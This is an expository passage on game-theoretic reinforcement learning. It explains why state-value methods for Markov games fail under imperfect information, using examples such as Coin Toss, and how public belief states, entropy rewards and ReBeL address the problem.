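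Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, show that if independent learners find out the exact value of each of their actions after every episode, their average play over $T$ episodes of a game with $H$ steps is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 22 episodes in a one-step game, 220,000 with five steps and 22 billion with ten. If the players see only the results of their own play, the guarantee also needs a reachability assumption.

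Discounting helps because only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter. For a fixed discount factor, the number of episodes then grows roughly like $(1/\varepsilon)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed discount factor, assuming that PPAD-complete problems take nearly exponential time.

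### When players read the whole plan in advance

In the correlated equilibria discussed so far, a player hears each recommendation only when she reaches the state it applies to. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger notion, the *normal-form correlated equilibrium*. A mediator gives each player her entire policy before the game, and she must still have no reason to deviate after seeing it. A traffic coordinator who sends self-driving cars their complete routes before departure would need this property.

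Ordinary backward induction no longer works, as a two-step example shows. Player 1 can stop and receive 1.25, or continue to a second state where both players choose between Bach and Stravinsky concerts. Player 1 gets 2 if both choose Bach and 1 if both choose Stravinsky, player 2 has the opposite preference, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The mediator tosses a fair coin to pick a concert for both. This is a correlated equilibrium of the second state with an expected payoff of 1.5 for player 1, so under backward induction she continues. But if she has read the whole plan and it is Stravinsky, she knows that continuing will bring her only 1, so she stops and takes 1.25. Stopping in that case raises her expected payoff over both coin outcomes from 1.5 to 1.625.

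Anagnostides and colleagues repair backward induction by choosing, in each stage game, a correlated equilibrium in which a player's expected payoff is the same whichever action the mediator recommends to her. The mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently. A player who sees her recommendations for later states early therefore learns nothing about her expected payoff in those states. In the example, the mediator could always recommend Bach in the second state.

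The algorithm finds such an equilibrium by solving a linear program for every combination of the players' payoff levels, up to a small rounding error. With 100 levels per player, there are 10,000 combinations for two players and $10^{20}$ for ten. The algorithm runs in time $S(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(m)}$, which is polynomial for any fixed number of players $m$. If the recommendations must be independent across states, the problem is PPAD-hard when there are many players, and also for three players when $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small.

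The algorithm needs to know the rules of the game. It also relies on the state being visible, which lets it solve the rest of the game separately from each state. It is not known whether an equally efficient method exists for two-player extensive-form games with imperfect information.

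## Why do state values stop working when players see only information sets?

All the algorithms so far rely on the value of a state, a number that depends on what can still happen and not on how the players got there. A player who sees only an information set can't always assign such a number to her situation. A game with one coin and one guess shows why.

### A guess that depends on another branch of the game

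Brown and Sandholm (2017) call this game Coin Toss in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. A fair coin lands on heads or tails, and only the max-player sees it. She can sell the coin, which gains her 0.50 if it shows heads and loses her 0.50 if it shows tails. If she plays on instead, the min-player guesses the side. She loses 1 if the guess is correct and gains 1 if it is wrong.

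Suppose the min-player guesses heads with probability $q$. Playing on is then worth $1-2q$ to the max-player if she has seen heads and $2q-1$ if she has seen tails. She compares each amount with what she would get for selling, so her best response earns

$$\tfrac12\max\{\tfrac12,\,1-2q\}+\tfrac12\max\{-\tfrac12,\,2q-1\}=\left|\,q-\tfrac14\right|.$$

The min-player should therefore guess heads with probability 1/4. The max-player then does equally well by selling and by playing on, whichever side she sees, and she earns 0 on average. If the min-player always guesses tails, the max-player can earn 0.25 by selling only tails. If the min-player always guesses heads, the max-player can earn 0.75 by selling only heads. (A later passage of the paper gives 3/4 as the probability of heads. This is a slip, since it would let the max-player earn 0.50.)

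Now suppose the prices are swapped, so that selling costs 0.50 with heads and pays 0.50 with tails. By symmetry, the max-player's best response earns $|q-3/4|$, and the min-player should guess heads with probability 3/4. Her infoset, her two guesses and their payoffs are the same as before, and the coin is still fair. Only the payoffs for selling have changed, in a branch that the players have already left by the time she guesses.

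The selling branch matters because the min-player's guess affects the max-player's earlier decision. If the min-player guesses heads too often, the max-player does better by playing on with tails than by selling it. To prevent this, the min-player has to take into account the max-player's payoff from selling.

This would not happen if both players could see the coin. The min-player would name the side it shows, whatever the prices, so playing on would be worth −1 in both states. Backward induction would compute this value at the last step and then show that the max-player should always sell.

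### Why the right odds are not enough

The min-player needs to know more than how likely each side is when she has to guess. In every equilibrium of Coin Toss, the max-player plays on equally often with heads and with tails, since otherwise the min-player could profit by guessing the more common side. The odds are therefore 50/50 when she guesses, unless the max-player always sells and she never gets to guess.

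These odds don't determine how she should guess, because each guess is right half the time and every value of $q$ is therefore optimal in the guessing part of the game considered alone. A solver that treats the infoset as a state with these odds would correctly compute a value of 0 and might return the policy "always guess heads". Against that policy, the max-player sells heads, plays on with tails and earns 0.75 instead of 0. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives the same kind of example for rock-paper-scissors, where every reply is optimal if the first player chooses all three throws equally often.

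In a Markov game, optimal strategies for the stage games always combine into an optimal policy for the whole game. This fails in Coin Toss, where a strategy can be optimal at the min-player's only infoset, under the correct odds, and still be a very bad policy.

The odds may also come from a rough solution of the whole game that a player wants to improve during play. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the max-player plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The min-player guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays the max-player 1. The most the max-player can earn against this policy is 0.50. After she plays on, the coin shows heads with probability

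$$\frac{3/4}{3/4+1/2}=0.6,$$

so solving the guessing part with these odds tells the min-player always to guess heads. The max-player can now earn 0.75, and the attempted improvement has made the policy worse. Brown and Sandholm call this method *unsafe subgame solving*. It has no guarantee, although it sometimes works well in practice.

Small errors are also more dangerous than in a Markov game. If the coin shows heads with probability $p$ when the min-player guesses, her best guess holds the max-player to $-|2p-1|$. This amount changes gradually with $p$, but her best guess switches from tails to heads as $p$ passes 1/2. For a max-player who has seen heads, the value of playing on then falls from 1 to −1. Schmid finds similar jumps in rock-paper-scissors. In a Markov game, the players lose at most $2H\delta$ in total from an error of $\delta$ in every stage payoff. In Coin Toss, a min-player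 who believes that $p$ is 0.501 instead of 0.5 chooses a policy that concedes 0.75.

### The value of an infoset

An infoset does have a value once we fix the players' policies. Let $I$ be an infoset of player $i$ and let $h$ stand for one of the situations she can't tell apart there. Brown and Sandholm define

$$v_i(I)=\frac{\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\,v_i(h)}{\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)} .$$

Here $v_i(h)$ is her expected payoff from $h$ onwards, and $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and her opponent make the choices that lead to $h$. Her own earlier choices don't appear in the weights because, with perfect recall, they are the same for every situation in the infoset and so cancel.

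Suppose the max-player in Coin Toss plays on with probability $x$ after heads and $y$ after tails. For the min-player, guessing heads is then worth

$$\frac{\tfrac12x\cdot1+\tfrac12y\cdot(-1)}{\tfrac12x+\tfrac12y}=\frac{x-y}{x+y}.$$

With $x=3/4$ and $y=1/2$, the infoset's value is 0.2. If the max-player switches to playing on only with tails, the value becomes −1. Because the value depends on a policy that the opponent is still changing, a learner can't estimate it as if it were a fixed feature of the game.

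When the player can see exactly which state she is in, each sum in the formula has a single term. The weight then cancels, so the value does not depend on the opponent's earlier policy.

The dependence affects the better-informed player too. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the value of an action may depend on how often the player chooses it. If the max-player plays on only with heads, a min-player who knows this guesses heads, and the max-player loses 1 when she plays on with heads. If she plays on more often with tails than with heads, the min-player guesses tails, and she wins 1 when she plays on with heads. Similarly, poker players bluff because a bet with a strong hand earns more from opponents who know that the bettor sometimes has a weak one.

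Backward induction cannot start in such a game, because the best guess depends on how often the max-player plays on with each side, and how often the max-player should play on depends on the guess. In a Markov game, the values at a step depend only on later steps. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, add that with several players, values depend on what each player believes about the others' beliefs. They prove that one can still compute values from public information if the values may depend on such beliefs.

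A game is harder to solve when it can't be divided into independent parts. Brown and Sandholm recall that dividing checkers this way helped researchers solve it completely. Researchers essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with about $10^{13}$ decision points, as a whole, but the no-limit version has about $10^{161}$, far too many for that approach.

### What the algorithms take from a visible state

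The table lists the main steps of the Markov-game algorithms and what happens to each when infosets replace states. The last column separates published observations from inferences about how the algorithms work.

| Step | What it needs from the state | What fails with infosets | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed-up target: reward plus next value | The next value depends only on later play | It also depends on the opponent's earlier policy | Brown and Sandholm; Schmid |
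| Stage game | Both players know which matrix they are playing | One strategy has to serve several matrices at once | Brown and Sandholm for subgames; inference for stage games |
| Visit counts and bonuses | Old and new visits have the same distribution of outcomes | The distribution changes as the opponent learns | Kozuno and colleagues for the change; inference for the bonuses |
| Simulator query | The learner can name the situation to sample | An infoset does not say which hidden situation to use | Inference |
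| Reachability assumption | Enough visits are enough to estimate a stage game | Visits do not determine the mix of hidden situations | Inference |
| V-learning's replay of past visits | All players have recorded the same visits | Their records contain different episodes | Jin and colleagues for the requirement; inference for the failure |

#### The target and the stage game

An information set has no value to back up until the opponent's earlier policy is fixed, so the learning target changes when that policy changes, even if every player acts the same way afterwards.

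Stage games also can't be solved separately for states that a player can't tell apart. In Coin Toss, the min-player's payoffs depend on whether the coin shows heads or tails. If the two cases were solved separately, she would have to guess heads in the first and tails in the second, which she can't do because she doesn't see the coin. The solver has to consider both cases together to find a single strategy for her.

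The number of cases a solver has to consider together can grow quickly. Schmid describes a card game in which the dealer chooses among four deals: both players get an ace, both get a king, both get a queen, or the first player gets a king and the second an ace. If the first player holds an ace, she knows that her opponent does too. But the opponent can't rule out that the first player has a king, and a first player with a king can't rule out that the second has a king too. The solver therefore has to consider these three deals together, even though the first player knows which one has occurred. It can consider the deal with two queens separately. In Texas hold'em, before any shared cards appear, each player has 1,326 possible hands, and the solver has to consider about 1.6 million combinations of the two hands together.

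Hiding part of the state is sometimes harmless. In the earlier game with the stake card turned face down, both players can still toss fair coins at every step. The method works there only because a fair toss is optimal whether the stake is low or high, so the min-player can follow the equilibrium of the visible game without seeing the card.

#### Counts and bonuses

A bonus can safely shrink with the number of visits only if each visit samples from the same distribution. This is true in a Markov game, so data from the first episode remain valid in the last.

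The data a player collects at an infoset depend partly on the opponent's policy. Kozuno and colleagues note that a player's transitions keep changing because her opponent is learning. Suppose the max-player in Coin Toss plays on with probability $x=3/4$ when the coin is heads and $y=1/2$ when it is tails. Over 1,000 episodes, she plays on 625 times on average, 375 of them with heads. The min-player responds by always guessing heads, so for the next 1,000 episodes the max-player plays on only with tails, which happens about 500 times.

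The min-player has now visited her infoset 1,125 times, and the coin showed heads on a third of those visits. A bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ would be about 0.03. But the current probability of heads is 0, so the estimate is off by 0.33, and collecting more data under changing policies might not correct it. The upper and lower estimates then no longer bound what the players could gain by deviating, and Nash-VI's guarantee depends on that bound.

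V-learning's bonus, by contrast, already allows for an opponent who changes her policy from visit to visit. The algorithm runs into difficulty in the final replay.

#### Simulators and reachability

With a simulator, the learner has to specify the state each sample starts from. To evaluate the guess "heads" in Coin Toss, Q-FTRL would have to specify which side the coin shows.

The right proportion of heads and tails depends on the max-player's policy one step earlier. Q-FTRL works backwards, so it hasn't computed that policy yet. If it chooses the side by a fair toss, both guesses score 0 on average, so apart from noise it keeps its initial policy of guessing each side half the time, which lets the max-player earn 0.25.

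Reachability assumptions don't help either. If the max-player always sells, the min-player never gets to guess, so both the strong and the mild assumption fail in Coin Toss. They would fail in the same way if the coin were visible, because one player's choice can cut off a whole branch. To isolate the effect of hiding the coin, suppose a rule forces the max-player to play on at least 10% of the time, whichever side the coin shows. The min-player now gets to guess in at least a tenth of the episodes. But depending on the max-player's policy, the coin may show heads in anywhere from 9% to 91% of those episodes, so the infoset's value is still undetermined even though it receives plenty of data.

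Spreading the visits evenly is also harder. Kozuno and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to find a policy that explores all infosets well without knowing the shape of the tree. Choosing actions uniformly may work badly if the tree is unbalanced. If one of two first actions leads to a single infoset and the other leads to 1,000, a player choosing uniformly spends half the episodes on the single one.

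#### V-learning's records

V-learning seems the best candidate for information sets, since each player needs only her own observations. She could run a bandit learner at every information set without knowing the hidden state. Problems arise when the players turn their training records into a final policy.

The shared random seed of Jin and colleagues selects the same past visit for every player only because they have all visited the same states. Suppose the players use it in Coin Toss and the coin shows heads in episodes 1, 2, 5 and 6. The max-player keeps a separate record for heads. The min-player sees nothing at the first step, so her record for that step contains every episode. If the seed selects the third visit, the max-player goes to episode 5 and the min-player to episode 3, when the coin showed tails. They then replay policies from different episodes, and the no-regret guarantee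 does not cover that combination.

In zero-sum games the players draw independently, but their records must still give the same weight to the same behaviour. This can fail when the min-player secretly decides, before the toss, whether to take part. Suppose that for the first 500 episodes she takes part 10% of the time and the max-player plays on only with heads. For the next 500, she always takes part and the max-player plays on only with tails.

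On average, the min-player gets to guess 25 times when the coin shows heads and 250 times when it shows tails, so the coin shows heads in only 9% of the cases she learns from. If the max-player gives all her past visits equal weight, her average policy plays on half the time with either side, which makes heads 50% likely when the min-player guesses. The min-player has therefore learned to respond to a different mix of heads and tails from the one her opponent's average policy produces. V-learning gives recent visits more weight, which would change these numbers, but nothing in the method makes the two mixes match.

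In a Markov game, this mismatch would do no harm, because once the players reach a state, it doesn't matter how often each of them used to go there.

Methods designed for infosets instead use the *counterfactual value*, which is an infoset's ordinary value multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to it. This weighting leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, so her decision to take part more often wouldn't distort the average. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) notes that ordinary sampled episodes don't provide this weighting, because both players' choices affect the probability of reaching an infoset.

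### Simultaneous moves hide something only briefly

The Markov-game algorithms already handle one kind of hidden information, because players who act at the same time don't see each other's choices. Why doesn't this cause the same problems?

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, study a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player has thrown scissors. With the first player's throws in the rows and rock, paper and scissors in that order, her payoffs are

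$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&2\\1&0&-2\\-2&2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In equilibrium, both players throw rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20% of the time.

One can draw this as a game in which the first player throws in secret and the second player then throws. After the first throw, the game is in one of three situations, each worth 0 in equilibrium. A solver that stops there and uses these values assigns 0 to every choice of the first player, so it cannot recover the proportions 40, 40 and 20. It might return "always throw rock", which loses 1 every time to an opponent who adapts.

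Dividing the game between the two throws is a mistake because the second player doesn't yet know what the first has thrown. Markov-game algorithms treat both throws as one step. They solve the whole matrix and assign values only to the states that follow, which the players can see.

Coin Toss has no such point between the toss and the end, because the coin stays hidden while the max-player decides and while the min-player guesses. One could treat the entire game as a single step and solve a matrix with a row for each of the max-player's four plans and a column for each guess. This is practical for a game with two decisions, but if cards stay hidden through several rounds of betting, the single step has to contain every round. In the three-step game with the face-down stake card, the matrix would need a row for each of the max-player's $2^{73}$ plans. Solving the five small stage games made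 such a matrix unnecessary when the card was face up.

### A fixed opponent turns infosets into states

A player can treat infosets as states if the opponent's policy is fixed. With perfect recall, each infoset contains the player's whole history of observations and actions. Given the opponent's policy, this history determines the probability of each hidden state, and therefore the probabilities of all later observations and rewards, so the player faces an ordinary Markov decision process in the shape of a tree.

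Computing a best response takes one more pass than with visible states. In a visible game, the player needs to know only what her opponent will do from the current state onwards. Schmid explains that with infosets, she must first work forwards from the start, using her opponent's earlier policy to compute the probability of each state in each infoset. She can then work backwards, choosing the best action at each infoset. Against $x=3/4$ and $y=1/2$ in Coin Toss, the forward pass gives a 60% chance of heads, and the backward pass chooses the guess "heads", worth 0.2.

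The player can also learn the response if she doesn't know the opponent's policy. Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*, do this with methods that choose among a list of options by adding a confidence bonus to each. Their options are complete deterministic plans. With 20 infosets and two actions at each, there are more than a million plans, but the learner doesn't have to try them all. She can write the value of a plan as

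$$V(\pi)=\sum_{\sigma\in X(\pi)}q(\sigma)\,\rho(\sigma),$$

where $X(\pi)$ contains the endings that are possible under plan $\pi$, $\rho(\sigma)$ is the payoff at ending $\sigma$, and $q(\sigma)$ is the probability that everything outside the player's control leads there. Whenever she plays a plan, the episode counts as a trial for every ending that was possible under it. The result improves the estimates for all other plans that share those endings.

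Shah and colleagues assume that the player knows the payoffs and prove bounds that add up one term for each ending instead of one for each plan. Their method's memory use and computation per step are polynomial in the size of the tree. They tested it on Kuhn poker (tens of states), Leduc poker (hundreds), and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves (millions). It consistently outperformed the available alternatives, especially in the larger games. Counts and bonuses work here because the opponent isn't learning, so old data stay valid.

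This doesn't contradict the earlier result that finding a best response in a Markov game can be computationally intractable. In the game with the lamp, the opponent remembers the whole history, so the max-player would need a separate infoset for every history she might see. With 40 coins, she can see more than a trillion sequences of coins alone, so a method that is polynomial in the number of infosets is of little use.

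Being able to find best responses isn't enough to find an equilibrium. Suppose the players of Coin Toss take turns responding to each other:

1. The min-player always guesses heads.
2. The max-player responds by selling heads and playing on with tails.
3. The min-player now knows that playing on means tails, so she always guesses tails.
4. The max-player responds by playing on with heads and selling tails.
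5. The min-player goes back to always guessing heads, and the cycle starts again.

Neither player's strategy converges. Averaging doesn't help, because the min-player then guesses heads half the time instead of a quarter of the time, and the max-player can earn 0.25 against that. Schmid shows that the same procedure reaches an optimal policy if players move in turn and can see everything, but can fail even in a matrix game with two actions per player. When moves are simultaneous, the Markov-game algorithms avoid such cycles by solving each stage game directly, which they can't do when players see only information sets.

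### The rules can still be learned

The transition rule doesn't depend on what the players can see. In Coin Toss, the coin lands on heads half the time, and a wrong guess pays 1, whatever policies the players use. If the learner can record the hidden states during training, as a program can when it deals the cards in its own practice games, she can estimate $P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)$ by counting, as in the plug-in method. Liu and colleagues make the similar point that having several players doesn't make the model harder to estimate and only requires a suitable method for solving the estimated game.

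Such estimates are useful even if the players see only infosets. Suppose that for every hidden state and joint action, draws from the estimated and true rules can be paired so that they agree with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the players use the same policies in both games, whole episodes agree with probability at least $1-H\delta$. When two episodes differ, their totals differ by at most $H$, so the expected totals are within $H^2\delta$ of each other.

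The argument doesn't depend on what the players see, so it also covers policies based only on infosets. If no player can gain by deviating in the estimated game, then deviating in the true game gains a player at most $2H^2\delta$. In a game with ten steps, $\delta=0.0005$ is enough for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

This approach doesn't work in the setting of Kozuno and colleagues, where players see only their own infosets and so can't count hidden states. Where it does work, the amount of data it needs grows with the number of hidden states, as in the model-based algorithms that Bai and colleagues list in their work on extensive-form games. There can be many more hidden states than infosets. The learner must still solve the estimated game, which she can't do one state at a time.

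## Can the hidden information be turned into a visible state?

An infoset has no fixed value because its value depends on how the opponent has played so far. One remedy is to make this dependence part of the state. Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a card game in which two players each privately receive one of 52 cards and take turns folding, calling or raising. In a second version, only a referee sees the cards. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to fold, call or raise with each card she might hold. The referee then draws an action using the probabilities she announced for her actual card and plays it for her.

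Nobody has private information in the second version. Both players can use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each of them holds each card, and they always get the same answer. A *public belief state* consists of these probabilities, 52 for each player in this game, together with everything both players have observed. It describes what an outsider would believe if they knew both policies but saw no cards. The players don't have to announce anything if their policies are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

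Garrido-Merchán gives an example from Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. Suppose the first player always checks (declines to bet) with a jack or a queen, and checks two thirds of the time with a king. After she checks, the probabilities that she holds the jack, queen and king are proportional to 1, 1 and 2/3, which gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. If she always bet with a king, the same check would rule out the king. The public belief state therefore depends on her policy as well as her action.

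### A recursion over beliefs

Let $\beta$ be the public belief state, and let $d$ be the *decision rule* that the player to move announces, which gives her action probabilities for each infoset she might be in. If both players then observe $o$, Bayes' rule turns $\beta$ into a new belief $\beta_{d,o}$. On the max-player's turn, the value is

$$V(\beta)=\max_d\Big\{r(\beta,d)+\sum_o P(o\mid\beta,d)\,V(\beta_{d,o})\Big\},$$

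where $r(\beta,d)$ is the expected immediate reward. On the min-player's turn, the maximum becomes a minimum. This is the recursion for a turn-based Markov game, with beliefs in place of states.

It succeeds where the earlier search failed in rock-paper-scissors with double stakes for scissors. The belief after the first throw is simply the announced policy, with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ for rock, paper and scissors. The second player picks the reply that is worst for the first, so

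$$V(r,p,s)=\min\{\,p-2s,\;\;2s-r,\;\;2(r-p)\,\}.$$

Twice the first term plus twice the second plus the third is always 0. The minimum therefore can't exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only if all three terms are 0. This requires $r=p=2s$, which gives the equilibrium proportions of 40, 40 and 20.

Brown and colleagues prove that every public belief state in a two-player zero-sum game has a unique value. They also show that the value is concave in the belief about the max-player's information sets because, as in this example, it is a minimum of linear functions. A search can therefore improve a decision rule step by step instead of trying every possible rule.

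### How much public information the values need

Kovařík and colleagues study searches that stop partway through a game and use a value function for the rest. They prove that one can evaluate a single *public state*, the set of all histories that fit what both players have observed, without considering the others. This requires only the probability with which each player's choices lead to each of her infosets in that state, rather than everything both players have done throughout the game.

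For example, suppose two players roll two dice each and show one of them. The public state contains 36 histories, one for each pair of hidden dice, but each player has only six infosets. Twelve probabilities are therefore enough as input to the value function, which can return twelve infoset values instead of 36 history values.

Public information is also necessary in general. Suppose two pairs of policies lead to the histories in a public state with the same probabilities, except that one pair never leads to a certain history. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the rest of the game can always be chosen so that another history in the same public state has a different equilibrium value under each pair. So a value function that ignores part of the public state will be wrong in some games, although less information may be enough in a particular game.

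Even values that come from an equilibrium can mislead a learner if they are correct only for situations that current play reaches. In an example from the paper, two players show coins, and the min-player pays 1 if they match and receives 1 otherwise. The max-player may then "go mad" and give her opponent 1,000, which she should never do. Suppose the value function is computed as if she would go mad after any coin she is not currently playing. If she shows heads and her opponent shows tails, she loses 1 every time. She would win by switching to tails, but the value function for tails is −999, so she never switches. The values must therefore also be correct at infosets that a player could reach by changing only her own policy. Kovařík and colleagues show how to correct them there, and the probabilities within the public state are still enough.

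### What it costs to use beliefs as states

The first problem is that beliefs form a continuous space. The bounds for Markov games grow with the number of states $S$, so they give no guarantee when $S$ is infinite. Rounding does not help much, because even with every probability in the card game rounded to a multiple of one tenth, there are about 90 billion possible beliefs about one player's card and about $8\times10^{21}$ pairs of beliefs. Exploration bonuses based on visit counts are of little use, because the same belief may never come up twice. The actions are continuous too, since each decision rule in the card game consists of 156 probabilities.

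The second drawback is that everyone must know the policies that produced the belief. This is easy to arrange in self-play, but a real opponent doesn't reveal her policy, and a player who assumes the wrong one starts from the wrong state. Even if the players announce their policies, the announcements can change which policies are in equilibrium, depending on the players' interests.

### Announcements among players with a shared payoff

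*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) studies decision makers who share a goal but have different information. In a one-step example, two players see a common bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A player's strategy specifies an action for each of the four combinations of the two bits they see, so each player has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare.

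A coordinator who sees only the common bit could give each player a *prescription*, a rule that turns that player's private bit into an action. Each player has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs for each value of the common bit. The coordinator can solve the two cases separately, which leaves only 32 pairs to compare.

The same construction works over many steps if the players remember everything they have in common. The coordinator then faces a single-agent problem with a hidden state, and using the belief as the state turns it into an ordinary Markov decision process. The players don't need a real coordinator, because each can work out the prescriptions from the common information. But the number of prescriptions grows quickly. With 52 cards and three actions, a player has $3^{52}$ possible prescriptions, or about $6\times10^{24}$.

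Announcing policies is harmless here because no teammate wants to exploit the information. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two players who both win if they show the same side of a coin, although the second doesn't see the first's choice. If the first shows heads with probability $p$, the second's best choice wins with probability $\max(p,1-p)$, which she can't calculate without knowing $p$. Once the first announces that she always shows heads, the second shows heads too and they always win. In general, every optimal deterministic policy of the belief game gives an optimal joint policy of the original game.

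The method also helps teams that play against each other, because teammates can announce their policies to one another. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) studies such games and bounds the number of prescriptions a team has to consider. In one of its examples, with three infosets and two actions, the bound is 27 and the true number is 8.

### Announcements between opponents

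If the first player in rock-paper-scissors with double stakes for scissors announces her equilibrium policy, every reply earns the second player 0 on average. Always throwing rock is therefore optimal in the game with announcements, where the first player can't change her policy afterward. In the original game, she could switch to paper and win every time.

Sokota and colleagues call this the *non-correspondence problem*. They prove that both games have the same value and that the first decision rule in any equilibrium with announcements belongs to some equilibrium of the original game. The later rules may not, because with announcements a player who moves later loses nothing by being careless.

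The loss can be as large as the payoffs allow. In the second example, Red first decides in secret whether to rig a game of matching coins. Blue then either opts out, which gives both players 0, or chooses heads or tails. Finally, Red chooses a side without seeing Blue's coin. If Red has rigged the game and Blue plays, Red wins 1 whichever sides they choose. In a fair game, Blue wins 1 if the coins match and Red wins 1 if they differ. Blue's only equilibrium strategy is to opt out, because Red might have rigged the game.

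With announcements, the following policies form an equilibrium:

1. Red announces a fair game. Rigging would gain her nothing, because Blue would hear of it and opt out.
2. Blue plays and tosses a fair coin. Favouring one side would hurt her, because Red would hear of that too and choose the other.
3. Red always chooses heads, which is as good as anything else against a fair coin.

Without announcements, both policies are as bad as possible, because Red can win 1 every time against Blue's policy by rigging the game, and Blue can win 1 every time against Red's by always choosing heads. These examples show that an equilibrium of the belief game need not induce an equilibrium of the original game, although Garrido-Merchán still writes in 2026 that it does.

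### Making the equilibrium unique

The trouble comes from ties, which leave a later player free to choose a reply that would be bad in the original game. Sokota and colleagues remove the ties by rewarding randomness. The players now compete over

$$\mathbb E\Big[\text{total reward}+\alpha\sum_{t\in T_1}\mathcal H(d_t)-\alpha\sum_{t\in T_2}\mathcal H(d_t)\Big],$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the steps at which the max-player and the min-player move, $\mathcal H(d_t)$ is the *entropy* of the mover's action probabilities at her actual infoset, and $\alpha>0$ sets the size of the reward. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely.

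In rock-paper-scissors with double stakes for scissors and $\alpha=0.01$, the first player now announces about 40.1% rock, 39.9% paper and 20% scissors. Against this policy, rock and paper each earn the second player about 0.007 more than scissors. Because of the entropy reward, her best reply is to choose each throw with probability proportional to $e^{u/\alpha}$, where $u$ is its expected payoff. She therefore throws rock and paper each about twice as often as scissors, which is close to her equilibrium policy in the original game.

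The theorem requires a unique equilibrium in every subgame, including those that start from beliefs the players would not normally reach. Under this condition, an equilibrium of the game with announcements gives the equilibrium of the original game with the same entropy rewards. The proof takes the decision rules in order. The first rule must belong to the unique equilibrium of the original game. After the first move, the rest of that equilibrium must be the unique equilibrium of the remaining game, so the second rule belongs to it too, and the same argument applies to each later rule.

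Entropy rewards guarantee uniqueness for every $\alpha>0$. So do penalties for departing from a fixed reference policy, provided that this policy gives every action a positive probability. The result is an equilibrium of the modified game, so it is only approximate without the extra rewards. If the game has $T$ steps and the reference policy gives every action at least probability $\epsilon$, the players' average gain from deviating is at most

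$$\alpha\,T\,|\log\epsilon| .$$

For two steps, three actions and $\alpha=0.01$, the bound is about 0.022. A smaller $\alpha$ brings the policies closer to equilibrium but makes them more sensitive to errors. In the example, the payoffs of a throw played 40% of the time and one played 20% of the time differ by only 0.007.

Sokota and colleagues tested the method on this version of rock-paper-scissors and on Kuhn poker. In rock-paper-scissors without entropy rewards, the policies approached an equilibrium of the game with announcements but remained easy to exploit in the original game. With entropy rewards that gradually shrank to zero, the policies approached an equilibrium of both games. Sokota and colleagues leave tests on large games to future work. They also mention concurrent work by Delage and colleagues, who extract approximate equilibria from a belief game without requiring uniqueness.

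### How ReBeL used beliefs in 2020

Three years earlier, Brown and colleagues had found another way around the problem in their program ReBeL ("Recursive Belief-based Learning"). Value functions over beliefs were not new. Schmid describes how DeepStack used them in 2017 to become the first program to beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. But DeepStack learned its values from randomly generated beliefs, with hand-written rules to make them realistic, whereas ReBeL learned from beliefs that came up when it played against itself:

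1. From the current public belief state, it builds the part of the game that covers the next few moves.
2. It solves this part with $T$ rounds of *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which repeatedly shifts the policy at each infoset towards actions that would have done better so far. In every round, it computes the beliefs at the end of this part under the current policies, and a neural network estimates the infoset values there.
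3. It adds the average infoset values at the starting belief to the network's training data.
4. It picks one of the rounds at random, follows that round's policies to a new belief and starts again from there. One player sometimes acts at random so that the program also sees unusual situations.

In a real match, ReBeL does not know its opponent's policy. It could assume that the opponent follows the final average policy from its search, but then the problem of ties returns. If the search for rock-paper-scissors gives the first player 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors, "always throw paper" is a best reply, and an opponent who expects it can win 2 every time by throwing scissors.

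ReBeL therefore picks a random round in matches too, and assumes that both players follow the policies from that round. The first player's policy varies from round to round, and so does the best reply. Any single reply may be "always throw rock", but the replies average out to an approximate equilibrium policy over all the rounds. An opponent who knows the algorithm can't exploit the reply because she doesn't know which round ReBeL picked.

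The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games and assumes that training has converged and that the network's error is at most $\delta$ at every belief the search may ask about. According to the proof, ReBeL then plays a Nash equilibrium up to an error of

$$k\,\delta+\frac{k'}{\sqrt T},$$

where $k$ and $k'$ depend on the game. (The theorem as printed also multiplies the second term by $\delta$. With a perfect network, this would give an exact equilibrium after a single round, so it must be a slip.) The theorem does not bound the amount of play needed to train such a network. The supporting result on training assumes an idealised table of values and unlimited repetitions.

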